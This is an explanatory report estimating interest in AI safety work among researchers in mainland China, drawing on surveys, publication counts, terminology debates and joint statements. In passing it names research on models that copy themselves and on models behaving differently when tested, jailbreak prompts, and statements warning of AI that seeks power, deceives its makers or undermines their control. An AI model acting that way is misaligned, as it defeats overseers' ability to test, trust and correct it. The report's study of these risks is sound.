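# How many Chinese researchers want to work on AI safety, and what encourages them

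## What does it mean to want to work on AI safety in China?

AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure or loss of human control. In China, university groups publish research on it, companies test their models for safety, and regulators write safety standards. No known survey has asked a representative sample of Chinese scientists and engineers whether they would like to do this work, so the number who would is unknown.

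The existing surveys cover opinions about AI, not whether researchers want to work on AI safety. Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, used a questionnaire distributed on WeChat to ask whether AI at or above the human level would threaten human existence. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports the views of 566 people on a halt to training the largest models. Corvino and Li (2024), in *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, polled students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, who are not yet researchers. Any estimate of how many researchers want to work on AI safety therefore has to combine opinion polls, publication records, staff lists and programme applications, and it depends heavily on what is included.

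### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All anquan Is the Same"), adopts a distinction in which safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. A self-driving car whose sensors perform poorly is a safety problem even if every part works as built. The same car running software that an attacker has altered is a security problem, which may then cause a safety problem. Chinese engineers know the difference, but Zhao argues that they lack a word that consistently marks it. Writers therefore have to convey it through context each time, and it is seldom clear in the titles, keywords and course names that someone counting safety researchers would check.

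Zhao wants engineers to keep *anquan* for safety and to use *anbao* (安保), a word familiar from the protection of embassies and staff abroad, for security. The proposal would not change existing laws and standards, since the older usage is already established there, and so far it is one scholar's suggestion. A search for "AI *anquan*" (人工智能安全) still returns work on both safety and security. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) complain in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that people sometimes use "AI safety" and "AI security" interchangeably in English too.

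Two narrower terms divide the field more usefully. Frontier AI safety concerns severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models, such as help with biological weapons or systems that escape human control. Responsible AI is the wider field, which also includes fairness, privacy, transparency, ethics review and rules on content. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise and the main source of data on the Chinese field, counts only frontier work. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) left out military weapons and the protection of model files and data, but included the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and the robustness of large models to attack, which many engineers would class as security. A team's name doesn't reliably show which kind of work it does. For example, Concordia listed ByteDance's Responsible AI team among its frontier groups, with papers on unlearning (removing particular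 knowledge from a trained model) and on watermarks for machine-written text.

An engineer who maintains the content filter at a Chinese chatbot company works on *anquan* in the regulator's sense, and on responsible AI, which includes content rules. Before a company may launch a model in China, it must file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and meet the regulator's standards. *How China Sees AI Safety* (Alex Colville, China Media Project, 2025) reports that these standards require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, monthly updates, and safeguards against 31 listed risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Concordia would not count the engineer's job as AI safety work. Counting it would mean including staff at every Chinese company with a public chatbot, whatever they think about dangerous AI.

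A colleague who writes jailbreaks, meaning prompts that trick a model into dropping its rules, is harder to classify. Concordia counts work on robustness to attack only if it involves frontier models, and acknowledges that this excludes many safety papers on smaller ones. It would therefore leave out a doctoral student who breaks a small open model but count a labmate who runs the same attack on a frontier one. The purpose of the work also matters, because the same technique can test whether a model will explain how to make a toxin or whether it will discuss the democratisation of Taiwan, a topic Colville found among the sample questions written to supplement the Chinese standard.

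Nearly every definition of AI safety research includes studies of loss of control. Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host who visited China in July 2026, highlights two such papers in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*: *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024), on models that copy themselves, and *Evaluation Faking* (2025), on how models behave when tested. According to Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, rates loss of control "medium-low priority" because it considers the risk very severe but unlikely soon.

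A single project can also move in or out of frontier safety. In April 2024 CAICT's AI safety benchmark included tests of a model's "appeal for power". The May 2025 update reported only hallucination, the invention of false facts, as Jeffrey Ding points out in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Someone counting frontier safety staff would have included the benchmark's team one year and dropped it the next. Ding translates *anquan* as "safety/security" rather than choosing one meaning. Concordia's own list of key research groups fell from 13 to 11 between October 2023 and May 2024, even as the monthly number of papers more than doubled, because Concordia had raised the entry requirement to three frontier safety papers in about a year.

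Analysts disagree about how far the political sense of the word dominates. Colville reports the view of Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that official documents have begun to include international concerns about catastrophic AI in the term. Colville replies that ten of the 17 companies that signed a voluntary safety pledge in December 2024 also contributed to the CAC's standards, so those standards are the better guide to what the companies meant. This is good evidence about the work companies must hire for. It is much weaker evidence about university groups, most of which have no public chatbot to file, and it doesn't show what the engineers themselves would choose to study.

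### Four numbers that get mixed up

Even with a fixed definition of AI safety, "interested in AI safety" can describe people who think the risks matter, who would like to work on them, who do some of this work, or who do it full time.

People who think the risks matter are probably the largest group. About 68% of Zeng and Sun's respondents believed that strong AI poses an existential risk, yet 77% believed it should be developed. Respondents could hold either view without intending to change jobs. Opinion polls, open letters and speeches are evidence only of this group's size.

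We know much less about who would like to work on the risks. A survey could ask researchers directly about careers. Applications to training programmes are some evidence, although applicants may also want a stipend or a line on a CV. Stated interest covers both what people say they believe and what they say they would like to work on. It is easy to state an interest, and a scientist at a state institution may have reasons to keep close to the official line, whatever it is.

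Some people who want to work on AI safety never apply because they have no suitable job to apply for. Latent interest is the number of people who would work on safety if suitable jobs, pay and status existed. Nick Corvino, one of the two people behind the student poll, writes in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, that he met plenty of talented people in Beijing who "would have loved to work on AI safety full-time". He found only a handful of posts for them and describes the work in China as more of a hobby than a career. He is describing people he met, and someone who writes about AI safety tends to meet people who care about it. His account is good reason to think that latent interest exists, but it is not enough to estimate how much there is.

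For people who do some safety work, the best evidence of interest is what they publish. By Labenz's account, Concordia's database showed 50 to 60 Chinese frontier safety papers a month by mid-2026. Papers, jobs and programme membership are all measures of revealed interest, which can overstate or understate how many people want to do the work. A student may write about jailbreaks because the supervisor has a grant for it, while a company engineer who spends years on safety without publishing is missing from the publication count. Publication records also reveal little about what researchers believe. Labenz asked a professor with many safety papers whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe over lunch, as some American researchers do. The professor said they did not, and asked whether Americans really did.

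The figure for full-time work is the smallest of the four and matters most for capacity. It is usually measured in full-time equivalents, so ten professors who each spend a fifth of their time on AI safety count as two. Calculating it requires staff lists and estimates of how people divide their time, and Chinese institutions seldom publish either. Counting authors is a poor substitute, because a paper with twelve authors may represent a year of one person's work or two weeks of work from each of them.

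A rise in one of these numbers is weak evidence of a rise in another. The content-filter engineer does *anquan* work all day, possibly with no interest in the risks, while the people Corvino met are interested but don't have such jobs. If the CAC doubled its testing requirements tomorrow, many more people would do *anquan* work, but the number who want to prevent an AI catastrophe might not change.

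### Who counts as a Chinese researcher

Researchers can be Chinese by nationality, training or place of work, and each definition includes different people. Nationality is the hardest to apply because papers and staff pages rarely record it. Analysts end up guessing from names, but they cannot distinguish Chinese citizens from Singaporeans or Americans of Chinese descent this way.

Researchers can also be classified by where they trained, which is easier to check. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and grouped them by the country of their first degree. This grouping includes the many people who studied in China and then left. But Zhang and colleagues note that very few respondents did their research in China, so the survey provides little evidence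 about China as a place to work.

The most useful test of who counts as a Chinese AI researcher is place of work, because the grants, regulators, employers and career ladders that might draw people into safety, or keep them out, act on whoever works in the country. A Chinese AI researcher is therefore a scientist or engineer who studies or builds AI at an institution in mainland China, whatever their passport. Staff at Microsoft Research Asia count, although their employer is American, and so does the European professor who, Labenz reports, is moving to Beijing to help found a safety hub at Tsinghua. This definition leaves out Chinese nationals at laboratories in California or London. Some of them may return to China and a few already advise students there, so they should be counted separately as possible recruits.

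Published data rarely follow this rule cleanly. Concordia collects papers with "substantial contribution from Chinese authors", a criterion that doesn't specify where those authors work. Its 2024 list of key groups included ByteDance's safety researchers, but its map of those groups left them off because the people who did the work were in the United States. Concordia's report also discusses work led from the University of Hong Kong, whose funding and rules differ from the mainland's, so any total should make clear whether it includes Hong Kong.

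In Zeng and Sun's sample, about 14% of respondents were AI scholars and 15% worked in AI research and development. Because the other 70% or so did something else, the headline percentages describe educated Chinese people with a phone and an interest in the subject more than AI professionals.

### Where AI researchers work

Five kinds of employer are relevant to AI safety work in China. Most of the safety groups on Concordia's 2024 list are at universities, notably Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. State-backed laboratories, chiefly the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, both build models and do safety research. Large companies such as Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent employ some engineers to develop models and others to get them through regulatory review. Start-ups such as DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI train their own models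 and face the same filing rules. State bodies, including CAICT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, help run the AI safety working group of TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, whose priorities for 2026 range from AI agents to personal data, according to AI Safety in China.

Much of the Western safety field grew out of independent nonprofits, which are nearly absent in China. Labenz found that universities do the equivalent work there, so the people doing it are on academic career tracks and answer to academic employers.

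The categories overlap, especially at the top. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that leading scientists at the two state-backed laboratories also hold university posts. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, also chairs TC260's working group. The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Corvino describes it as a network of people already employed at Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, CAICT and elsewhere, so adding its members to those institutions' staff lists would count the same people twice.

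## What do surveys show about Chinese students' and researchers' views of AI risk?

Most Chinese students and AI professionals surveyed expect AI to do good, and most also want binding rules for it. The share who think AI could threaten human existence ranges from 17% to 68%, depending on who is asked and how. The newest of these surveys is from 2024.

Students at two elite universities are the best documented group, and a few international polls include the Chinese general public. Researchers working in China matter most for the size of the field, but they appear mainly as small subgroups in surveys of other populations.

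### Students at Tsinghua and Peking universities

Corvino and Li ran their poll from 18 to 20 April 2024 on Treehole (树洞), a pair of online platforms open only to current students of the two universities. Each respondent received a random payment of 3 to 20 yuan through WeChat, which prevented anyone from answering twice on one account. The poll received 1,028 valid responses, split almost equally between the two universities. About 60% of them came from men, close to Corvino and Li's estimate for the student bodies. The questions were modelled on earlier polls, mainly an American one by the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

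Four in five students agreed that "AI will do more good than harm for society", and 7.5% disagreed. Men were somewhat more optimistic than women (83% compared with 76%). Similarly, in a 2022 poll by the research company Ipsos, 78% of Chinese respondents saw more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 35% of Americans.

Support for state control was stronger still, with 85.3% agreeing that the Chinese government should regulate AI and 6% disagreeing. (The summary at the top of the published article gives 31% because it is missing the digits before the decimal point.) Corvino and Li deliberately named no agency in the question, and they named no particular rule either, so students who wanted stricter content filters would have given the same answer as students who wanted licences for the largest models. They also didn't ask about regulating anything else, so the result may reflect students'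 views of government more than their views of AI.

When asked whether they agreed that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", 60.7% of students disagreed and 25.7% agreed. Corvino and Li take disagreement to mean that students think cooperation is necessary. That is the natural reading, but a student who expects AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments do would also have disagreed.

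Fewer students worried about catastrophe. When Corvino and Li asked how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the human race, 17.3% were on the worried side and 63.7% were on the unworried side. The article gives a question about worry but reports the answers as agreement and disagreement, so it is unclear whether the majority rejected the possibility or just did not worry about it. Students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics as a likely cause of human extinction.

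However, about 31% of the Chinese students Corvino and Li surveyed worried about AI's effects on their own lives, and 49% worried somewhat or not at all. In the American poll that the question came from, 72% worried little or not at all, so the Chinese students were less relaxed about daily life, though they were more optimistic about society. Asked which AI risk concerned them most, 26.6% chose surveillance or loss of privacy. Existential risk was the second most common first choice, but it fell to third, behind misinformation, when Corvino and Li also counted lower rankings.

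Corvino and Li break down some answers by gender and university but none by subject of study, so their results can't be used to compare computer science students with law students. The comparison between universities is a poor substitute. Tsinghua students, who reported more familiarity with AI, were less likely than Peking students to think that AI would ever surpass human intelligence, but that might reflect either technical knowledge or who reads Treehole at each university. Corvino and Li warn against extending the results beyond the two campuses.

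### The general public

Evidence about the wider public is more limited than the Ipsos figure suggests. In ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, Jeffrey Ding notes that 20% of Chinese respondents to the 2019 World Risk Poll answered "don't know" to its question about AI. He also cites a survey by Kostka and colleagues in which 17% of Chinese respondents supported private companies using facial recognition, compared with 30% of Americans. Ding says he does not know whether the Chinese public is more optimistic about AI than the American public, and he is wary of sweeping claims about an enthusiasm gap.

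The Ipsos poll doesn't contradict the World Risk Poll, because it came three years later and asked about different things. Someone can like AI in general and object to a shop scanning their face. Neither poll is a guide to the views of researchers, who know more about the technology and earn their living from it.

### AI professionals in China

Zeng and Sun ran their questionnaire on strong AI from 18 May to 14 July 2021. They circulated it on WeChat and invited senior scientists through the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and three professional societies. About 300 AI professionals answered, some of whom may have been students, since they aimed the survey mainly at young and middle-aged AI students and scholars.

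More respondents outside AI than inside it believed that strong AI would pose an existential risk, and the AI professionals were keener to develop it. Among the 63 respondents with fellowships or similar honours from the Beijing Academy or the societies, 72% saw an existential risk, compared with 68% of the whole sample, a difference of only two or three people in a group that size. Of these 63, 79% also wanted strong AI developed. When respondents described the risks in their own words, the most common worry was that people would be unable to control such a system.

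Corvino and Li misread one result from this survey. They write that around 90% of respondents expected strong AI to appear only "after 2120". Zeng and Sun's figure was 89%, and it counted everyone who chose any date, including the last option, "after 2120". The most popular answer was 2050. A reader who believed the mistaken version would think that almost all Chinese respondents considered strong AI a problem for the next century, which would be a good reason not to work on its safety now.

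The forecasts are also old. In 2021, only about three of the 63 honoured scientists thought autonomous AI could reach the human level by 2030. ChatGPT appeared the following year. In an international survey of researchers, the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task then moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. No comparable later figure exists for the people Zeng and Sun surveyed.

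Zeng's team ran another survey in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. By 4 April the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence had collected anonymous online answers from 566 people across China. Of these, 27.4% supported the pause, another 5.7% wanted to pause all research on large models, 30.6% opposed the pause, and 29.5% thought it would have no effect.

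People working on large models were the most likely to oppose a pause, at 45.7%. Yet 81.4% of them wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in services to society, compared with 93.2% of other AI professionals and 90.8% of all respondents. These subgroups were small. The percentages for people working on large models match 32 and 57 people out of 70, so that group probably had about 70 members.

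A year later, 35% of students in Corvino and Li's poll supported a worldwide pause, close to the 33% who had wanted some kind of pause in 2023. Opposition was higher among the students, at 43%, but they could only agree, disagree or stay neutral, so those who thought a pause pointless may well have chosen "disagree".

Support for the mandatory framework is harder to interpret. The question combined ethics, safety and governance and didn't specify what the framework would contain, so respondents probably had little reason to oppose it beyond concerns about paperwork. Zeng's team concludes that the vast majority of AI researchers know the risks and "are willing to take actions" to support such frameworks. The data support the claim about awareness better than the claim about willingness to act, because respondents approved of a rule but weren't asked to do anything.

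### Chinese respondents in international surveys

International surveys sample AI researchers more carefully but reach very few in China. Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 conference authors in September and October 2019, and 17% of them answered at least part of the questionnaire. Only respondents in the United States and China saw a pair of questions about trust in the two countries' militaries. Ten of the 126 answers came from people in China.

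Researchers who took their first degree in China and mostly worked elsewhere are easier to study. In one survey, 42 of them averaged 1.98 for familiarity with AI safety research, on a scale from 0 to 4 where 4 meant, for example, having worked on it. The 56 with American first degrees averaged 2.48. Zhang and colleagues defined the field broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and more faithful to their operator's intentions, so unfamiliar jargon about extinction isn't the only reason for the gap.

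The Chinese-trained researchers nevertheless attached at least as much importance to the problem. Asked how important it was over the next ten years to make AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, they gave it 2.53 out of 3, against 2.19 for the American-trained. The two groups gave almost identical scores to preventing critical system failures. These subgroups had between 22 and 43 members, so chance could account for much of the difference on alignment. The Chinese-trained researchers' combination of similar concern and less knowledge of the research would be expected if they had more interest in safety than opportunities to learn about it, though other explanations are possible, including modesty in rating their own knowledge.

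Across all countries, 68% of the respondents wanted AI safety research to have higher priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The definition had changed, so some of the rise may come from the new wording. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 authors from leading AI venues in October 2023 and again found broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks deserved more priority. The survey is part of a series run since 2016 by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 round. The headline figures combine researchers from every country, so they don't show whether those in China agree.

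*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London study, has the largest sample for which we know the share of respondents working in China. It analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024, after email invitations went to 99,516 people who had written AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024. Of the 3,765 respondents who named the country where they worked, 8%, or about 300 people, named China. They were probably more internationally minded than other AI researchers in China, since the questionnaire was only in English and went only to people who had published in English.

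O'Donovan and colleagues do not report these 300 answers separately, although a separate table would be the best available evidence on researchers working in China. Worldwide, 87% of their respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The Chinese results are similar in this respect.

### Why the answers on extinction differ

In Zeng and Sun's survey, 68% of respondents saw an existential risk from AI, while 17% of the students Corvino and Li surveyed worried about one. That gap is too wide to be explained by a change in opinion between 2021 and 2024, and most of it probably comes from differences in the questions. Results from international surveys of researchers vary just as widely.

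| Survey | Who answered | What they had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Sun, 2021 | 1,032 people in China, 29% of them in AI | Whether strong AI poses an existential risk | 68% said it does |
| Corvino and Li, 2024 | 1,028 students in Beijing | How worried they were that AI could threaten the human race | 17% on the worried side |
| Corvino and Li, 2024 | The same students | Which AI risk concerned them most | Existential risk second in first-choice votes |
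| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 researchers worldwide | The chance of an outcome as bad as extinction | 38% to 51% gave at least 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 3,718 written answers from researchers worldwide | The one thing that worried them most about AI | 3% named existential risk |

Zeng and Sun asked about AI that would, by definition, be at least as intelligent as humans, whereas Corvino and Li asked about "machines with AI", which could include everyday chatbots. Only half of the students believed that AI would ever be more intelligent than humans, and those who doubted it had little reason to fear extinction. People can also accept that a risk exists without worrying about it, as many do with asteroid strikes.

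How students rank AI risk depends on what they compare it with. Misaligned AI came last when they compared it with nuclear war and pandemics, but existential risk ranked well when they compared it with bias and inequality. Either result alone could give a misleading picture of students' views.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction, as the AI Impacts surveys do, because they think this treats researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Their own open question recorded only each researcher's greatest worry, so it may miss the concern of someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% but worries more about fraud. They also put answers about alignment and control (4%) and about superintelligent or sentient systems (2%) in separate categories, so concern about losing control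 of AI was somewhat more common than the 3% implies. These percentages can't simply be added, because one answer could fall into as many as three categories.

So whether a claim such as "most Chinese researchers worry about existential risk" is true depends on the survey question. The 68% is the better guide to how many people in and around Chinese AI accept the idea when asked about it. The 17% is closer to the share of students who actively worry about it, and such people seem more likely to look for work on it.

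### Why optimism and support for strict rules go together

In both surveys that asked about benefits and rules, most respondents must have both expected benefits and wanted rules. In the student survey, 80% expected more good than harm and 85.3% wanted regulation, so at least 65% held both views. In the 2023 survey, 86% thought large models would be good for society, and the same calculation gives an overlap of at least 76%.

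Corvino and Li consider the combination of optimism about AI and support for regulation distinctive, because they write that optimists in other countries typically want less regulation. The American polls they cite only partly support this, since between 55% and 82% of Americans also favoured some form of government regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues describe an American survey of 1,013 AI experts by the Pew Research Center, in which the experts were more optimistic than the public but shared its wish for more regulation. They also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the proportion among the public. Being both optimistic and concerned about AI seems quite common among people who know the field.

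People who opposed the pause in 2023 wrote that development and governance were both necessary, and that the challenges of large models called for a response but did not justify stopping. A mandatory framework lets developers continue their work, while a pause would halt it. This would explain why the group most hostile to the pause still backed the framework by four to one. Developers might also support safety rules out of self-interest, because a company that complies with them can sell its product more easily to a hospital or a ministry.

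Trust in whoever writes the rules may matter too. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Those with Chinese first degrees rated the Chinese government 1.30, compared with 0.14 among those with American first degrees. The Chinese-trained group also trusted technology companies, including Western ones, more than the American-trained group did. But only 14 Chinese-trained respondents rated the Chinese government, and the group trusted it considerably less than scientific associations (2.21) and the European Union (2.06).

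Respondents who favour both AI and its regulation may be repeating official policy, because Beijing has promoted and regulated AI since at least 2021. Students had to submit a WeChat account to receive their payment, and Corvino and Li acknowledge that they could not easily control for students' fear of the authorities. On the two questions they consider politically sensitive, about regulation and cooperation with America, the majority gave the answer the government would prefer.

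Students ranked surveillance, an awkward subject in China, as the top AI risk, which is some evidence against wholesale self-censorship. However, the survey item also covered loss of privacy, so a student could have chosen it with advertisers in mind. Self-censorship probably inflated the 85% somewhat. It is less likely to explain the optimism, which also appears in anonymous answers and among researchers abroad.

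### Why opinions do not predict careers

A student who wants the government to regulate AI expects officials to do the work, and an engineer who supports a mandatory framework may expect the compliance department to do it. Confidence in the state could even weaken people's motive to work on safety if they think the problem is already being handled. Nobody has tested this on Chinese students.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to linking opinions with work, because they asked about both the priority of safety research and familiarity with it. Although 68% wanted the field to have higher priority, only 15% chose the top level of familiarity, meant for people who had, for instance, worked on the topic. The two answers were only weakly linked. Moving from no familiarity to the top level was associated with a rise of about 0.4 points on a priority scale from −2 to 2, an effect barely distinguishable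 from zero.

Among respondents in all countries, about 74% opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own employer began developing them. So fewer than half of the objectors were prepared to risk their jobs, even in answer to a hypothetical question. Wanting more safety research is a milder feeling than opposing autonomous weapons, and acting on it means finding a new job as well as leaving an old one. Respondents with Chinese first degrees also clearly opposed work on these weapons, but less strongly than those trained in the US.

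Optimism about AI is no better at predicting who wants to work on safety. Someone who expects AI to transform medicine may want to make it safe enough for hospitals, or may want to build it as fast as possible, and both would tick "more good than harm". Fear is a poor predictor too. If nearly everyone in Zeng and Sun's survey answered both questions, at least 45% of respondents must have seen an existential risk in strong AI and wanted it developed anyway. Some of them may have thought they could best reduce the danger by working on the technology themselves, which would lead them into the laboratories that build it.

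In Corvino and Li's poll, 17% of students, or 178 people, were worried about AI. The poll doesn't show how many of them want to work on AI safety, because it doesn't distinguish students as keen as the people Corvino met in Beijing from worried students heading for other careers, such as finance.

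## What do leading Chinese scientists say about AI risk?

Several of China's most senior AI scientists have warned that AI could escape human control, and some have signed statements calling for binding limits on it. Besides surveys, which reach few researchers working in China, these warnings are the main evidence of what the field thinks. They come from a small group, with about 25 people accounting for all the mainland Chinese signatures on the four best-documented joint statements.

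Public statements in China need careful reading. Logogram argues that prominent people there rarely contradict Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message whether or not they believe it. It adds that they have considerable room to speak on questions where the leadership has not settled its view. Some may also comment on safety to be seen as among the world's far-sighted technologists, which Logogram thinks is most likely when their engagement with the subject is recent and limited.

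It is less plausible that Chinese scientists talk about AI risk as a show for foreigners. Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst, told a Congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected nobody in China was having a parallel conversation about AI's risks. Logogram's examples contradict this. Most of them come from Chinese-language sources, including many speeches to purely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad.

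### What the scientists have said

Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has one of the longest records of writing about AI risk. In 2015 he wrote that machines could match or surpass the human brain. He hoped that a "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that he might be too optimistic. In 2021 he and six colleagues published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever humans can. They traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram finds the paper muddled. For example, Huang and his colleagues propose evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, then call this approach extremely difficult in the next paragraph.

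Huang signed the 2023 pause letter, but by mid-2025 he preferred to speed up defences, saying it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear.

Zhang Bo, who helped set up Tsinghua University's AI research group in 1978, has worried more about systems already in use. People had expected to lose control of robots only when they approached human intelligence, he said in a 2022 speech, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about how hard neural networks are to control. He highlighted biased algorithms and fraud using deepfakes (faked video or audio of real people), and at the time he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to make weapons. He has also said that humans would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products,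 so he has a commercial reason to stress the subject.

Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, both lead institutes at Tsinghua. They have made their strongest commitments in documents written with others, such as the statement they signed at the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), which they helped convene in October 2023. It went much further than their individual remarks at the time, when Yao spoke of working together "to ensure the safe progress of AI" and Zhang called heavy investment in frontier safety research "crucial".

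Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose team ran the 2023 poll on the pause letter, has made the most direct case for slowing down. He told the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, on 9 January 2026 that current safety methods would probably not work on superintelligent AI, and that countries should slow the race towards it and find a solution together. Colville (2026) notes in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* that Zeng recommended Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative as the way to do this.

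Two weeks earlier the paper had run an article in which Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, said that AI should be "people-centred" and named the United Nations among the bodies that should ensure it. Colville reads both articles as endorsements of a China-centred system of governance. That reading fits the channels the two men recommended, but it doesn't explain Zeng's doubt that existing safety methods will work, a technical judgement he didn't need to make to endorse the Party's formula about people-centred AI.

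### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. He calls this principle the "AI-45° Law" because equal progress makes a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. A system falls below the line when its capability has grown faster than its safety. Logogram notes that METR, an American group that evaluates AI systems, published a similar graph of dangerous capabilities against protective measures shortly before Zhou presented the principle in a speech, and suspects that METR's graph influenced him.

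*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a position paper from the Shanghai AI Lab and Tsinghua, builds a roadmap around the idea. It sorts safety techniques into three layers. The lowest, "approximate alignment", includes further training on examples of good behaviour. Techniques in the middle layer let developers intervene in a system to control it more precisely, and those in the top layer get the system to reflect on its own actions and values. The roadmap also has five levels of trustworthiness, from perception through reasoning, decision-making and autonomy to collaboration between systems. At higher levels, a system's safety depends more on the upper two layers.

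Logogram questions some of the sorting. Unlearning is in the bottom layer and training on human feedback is in the middle one, although both often adjust a model through further training. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, is listed as a technique, but it is still mostly a research goal.

Safety and capability also have no common unit, so a developer could produce a 45-degree line by changing the scale of one axis. The slogan leaves open whether, when safety falls behind, a laboratory should hold back its next model or put more people on safety.

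Logogram does credit Zhou with supporting one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China. He has since argued for making "safe AI" instead of making AI safe afterwards, and presents the SafeWork line of research as his main effort to do this. Its key model, SafeWork-R1, learns from worked examples of reasoning and then from rewards for answers that a program can check. Logogram sees no fundamental difference between this and the usual way of training a large model.

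### Joint statements and who signed them

The first IDAIS statement appeared on 31 October 2023, just before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, gives the text. The signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They asked leading developers to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They also asked governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion, and to require the registration of models above a certain capability.

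A week earlier, a separate paper had made the same one-third request of companies and governments (Insurance Journal, 2023). Yao signed that paper too, according to Reuters' *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*.

Three more dialogues with published lists of signatories followed. The counts below come from the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The Venice row also includes Zhang Yaqin, who is missing from that page's Venice list but marked as a signatory in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, another page on the series. The counts include people at mainland Chinese institutions and Fu Ying, a former diplomat whose entry gives no affiliation, but not a Chinese doctoral student in Zurich.

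| Dialogue | Main message | Signatories | From mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | One third of research budgets for safety; registration and audits of advanced models | 19 | 4 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its makers or helps to build weapons of mass destruction | 24 | 13 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safety as a "global public good"; emergency agreements between states | 32 | 12 |
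| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some systems can already undermine their makers' control; verifiable global red lines | 32 | 15 |

These 44 Chinese signatures belong to 25 people. Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed all four statements, Zeng and Xue signed three each, and Huang signed one. Zhou attended the Shanghai meeting but is not on its list of signatories, and Zhang Bo is on none of the four lists. About 20 of the 25 are scientists, engineers or heads of technical organisations. The others are the head of Concordia AI, two governance scholars (one of them Xue), an investor and Fu Ying. Zhipu AI, ByteDance, StepFun and RealAI each had staff who signed at least one statement. Nobody signed on behalf of Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek or Moonshot.

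The number of signatures also depends on who was invited. The Chinese share was highest in Beijing, where many of the signatories work, so the rise from four to 13 Chinese signatories in five months is weak evidence that concern tripled.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang Yaqin as signatories. The institute also lists Peng Zhang, a company executive who is apparently the head of Zhipu AI. The statement had almost 65,000 signatures by the time of the institute's newsletter, so the Chinese signatories are notable for their seniority rather than their number.

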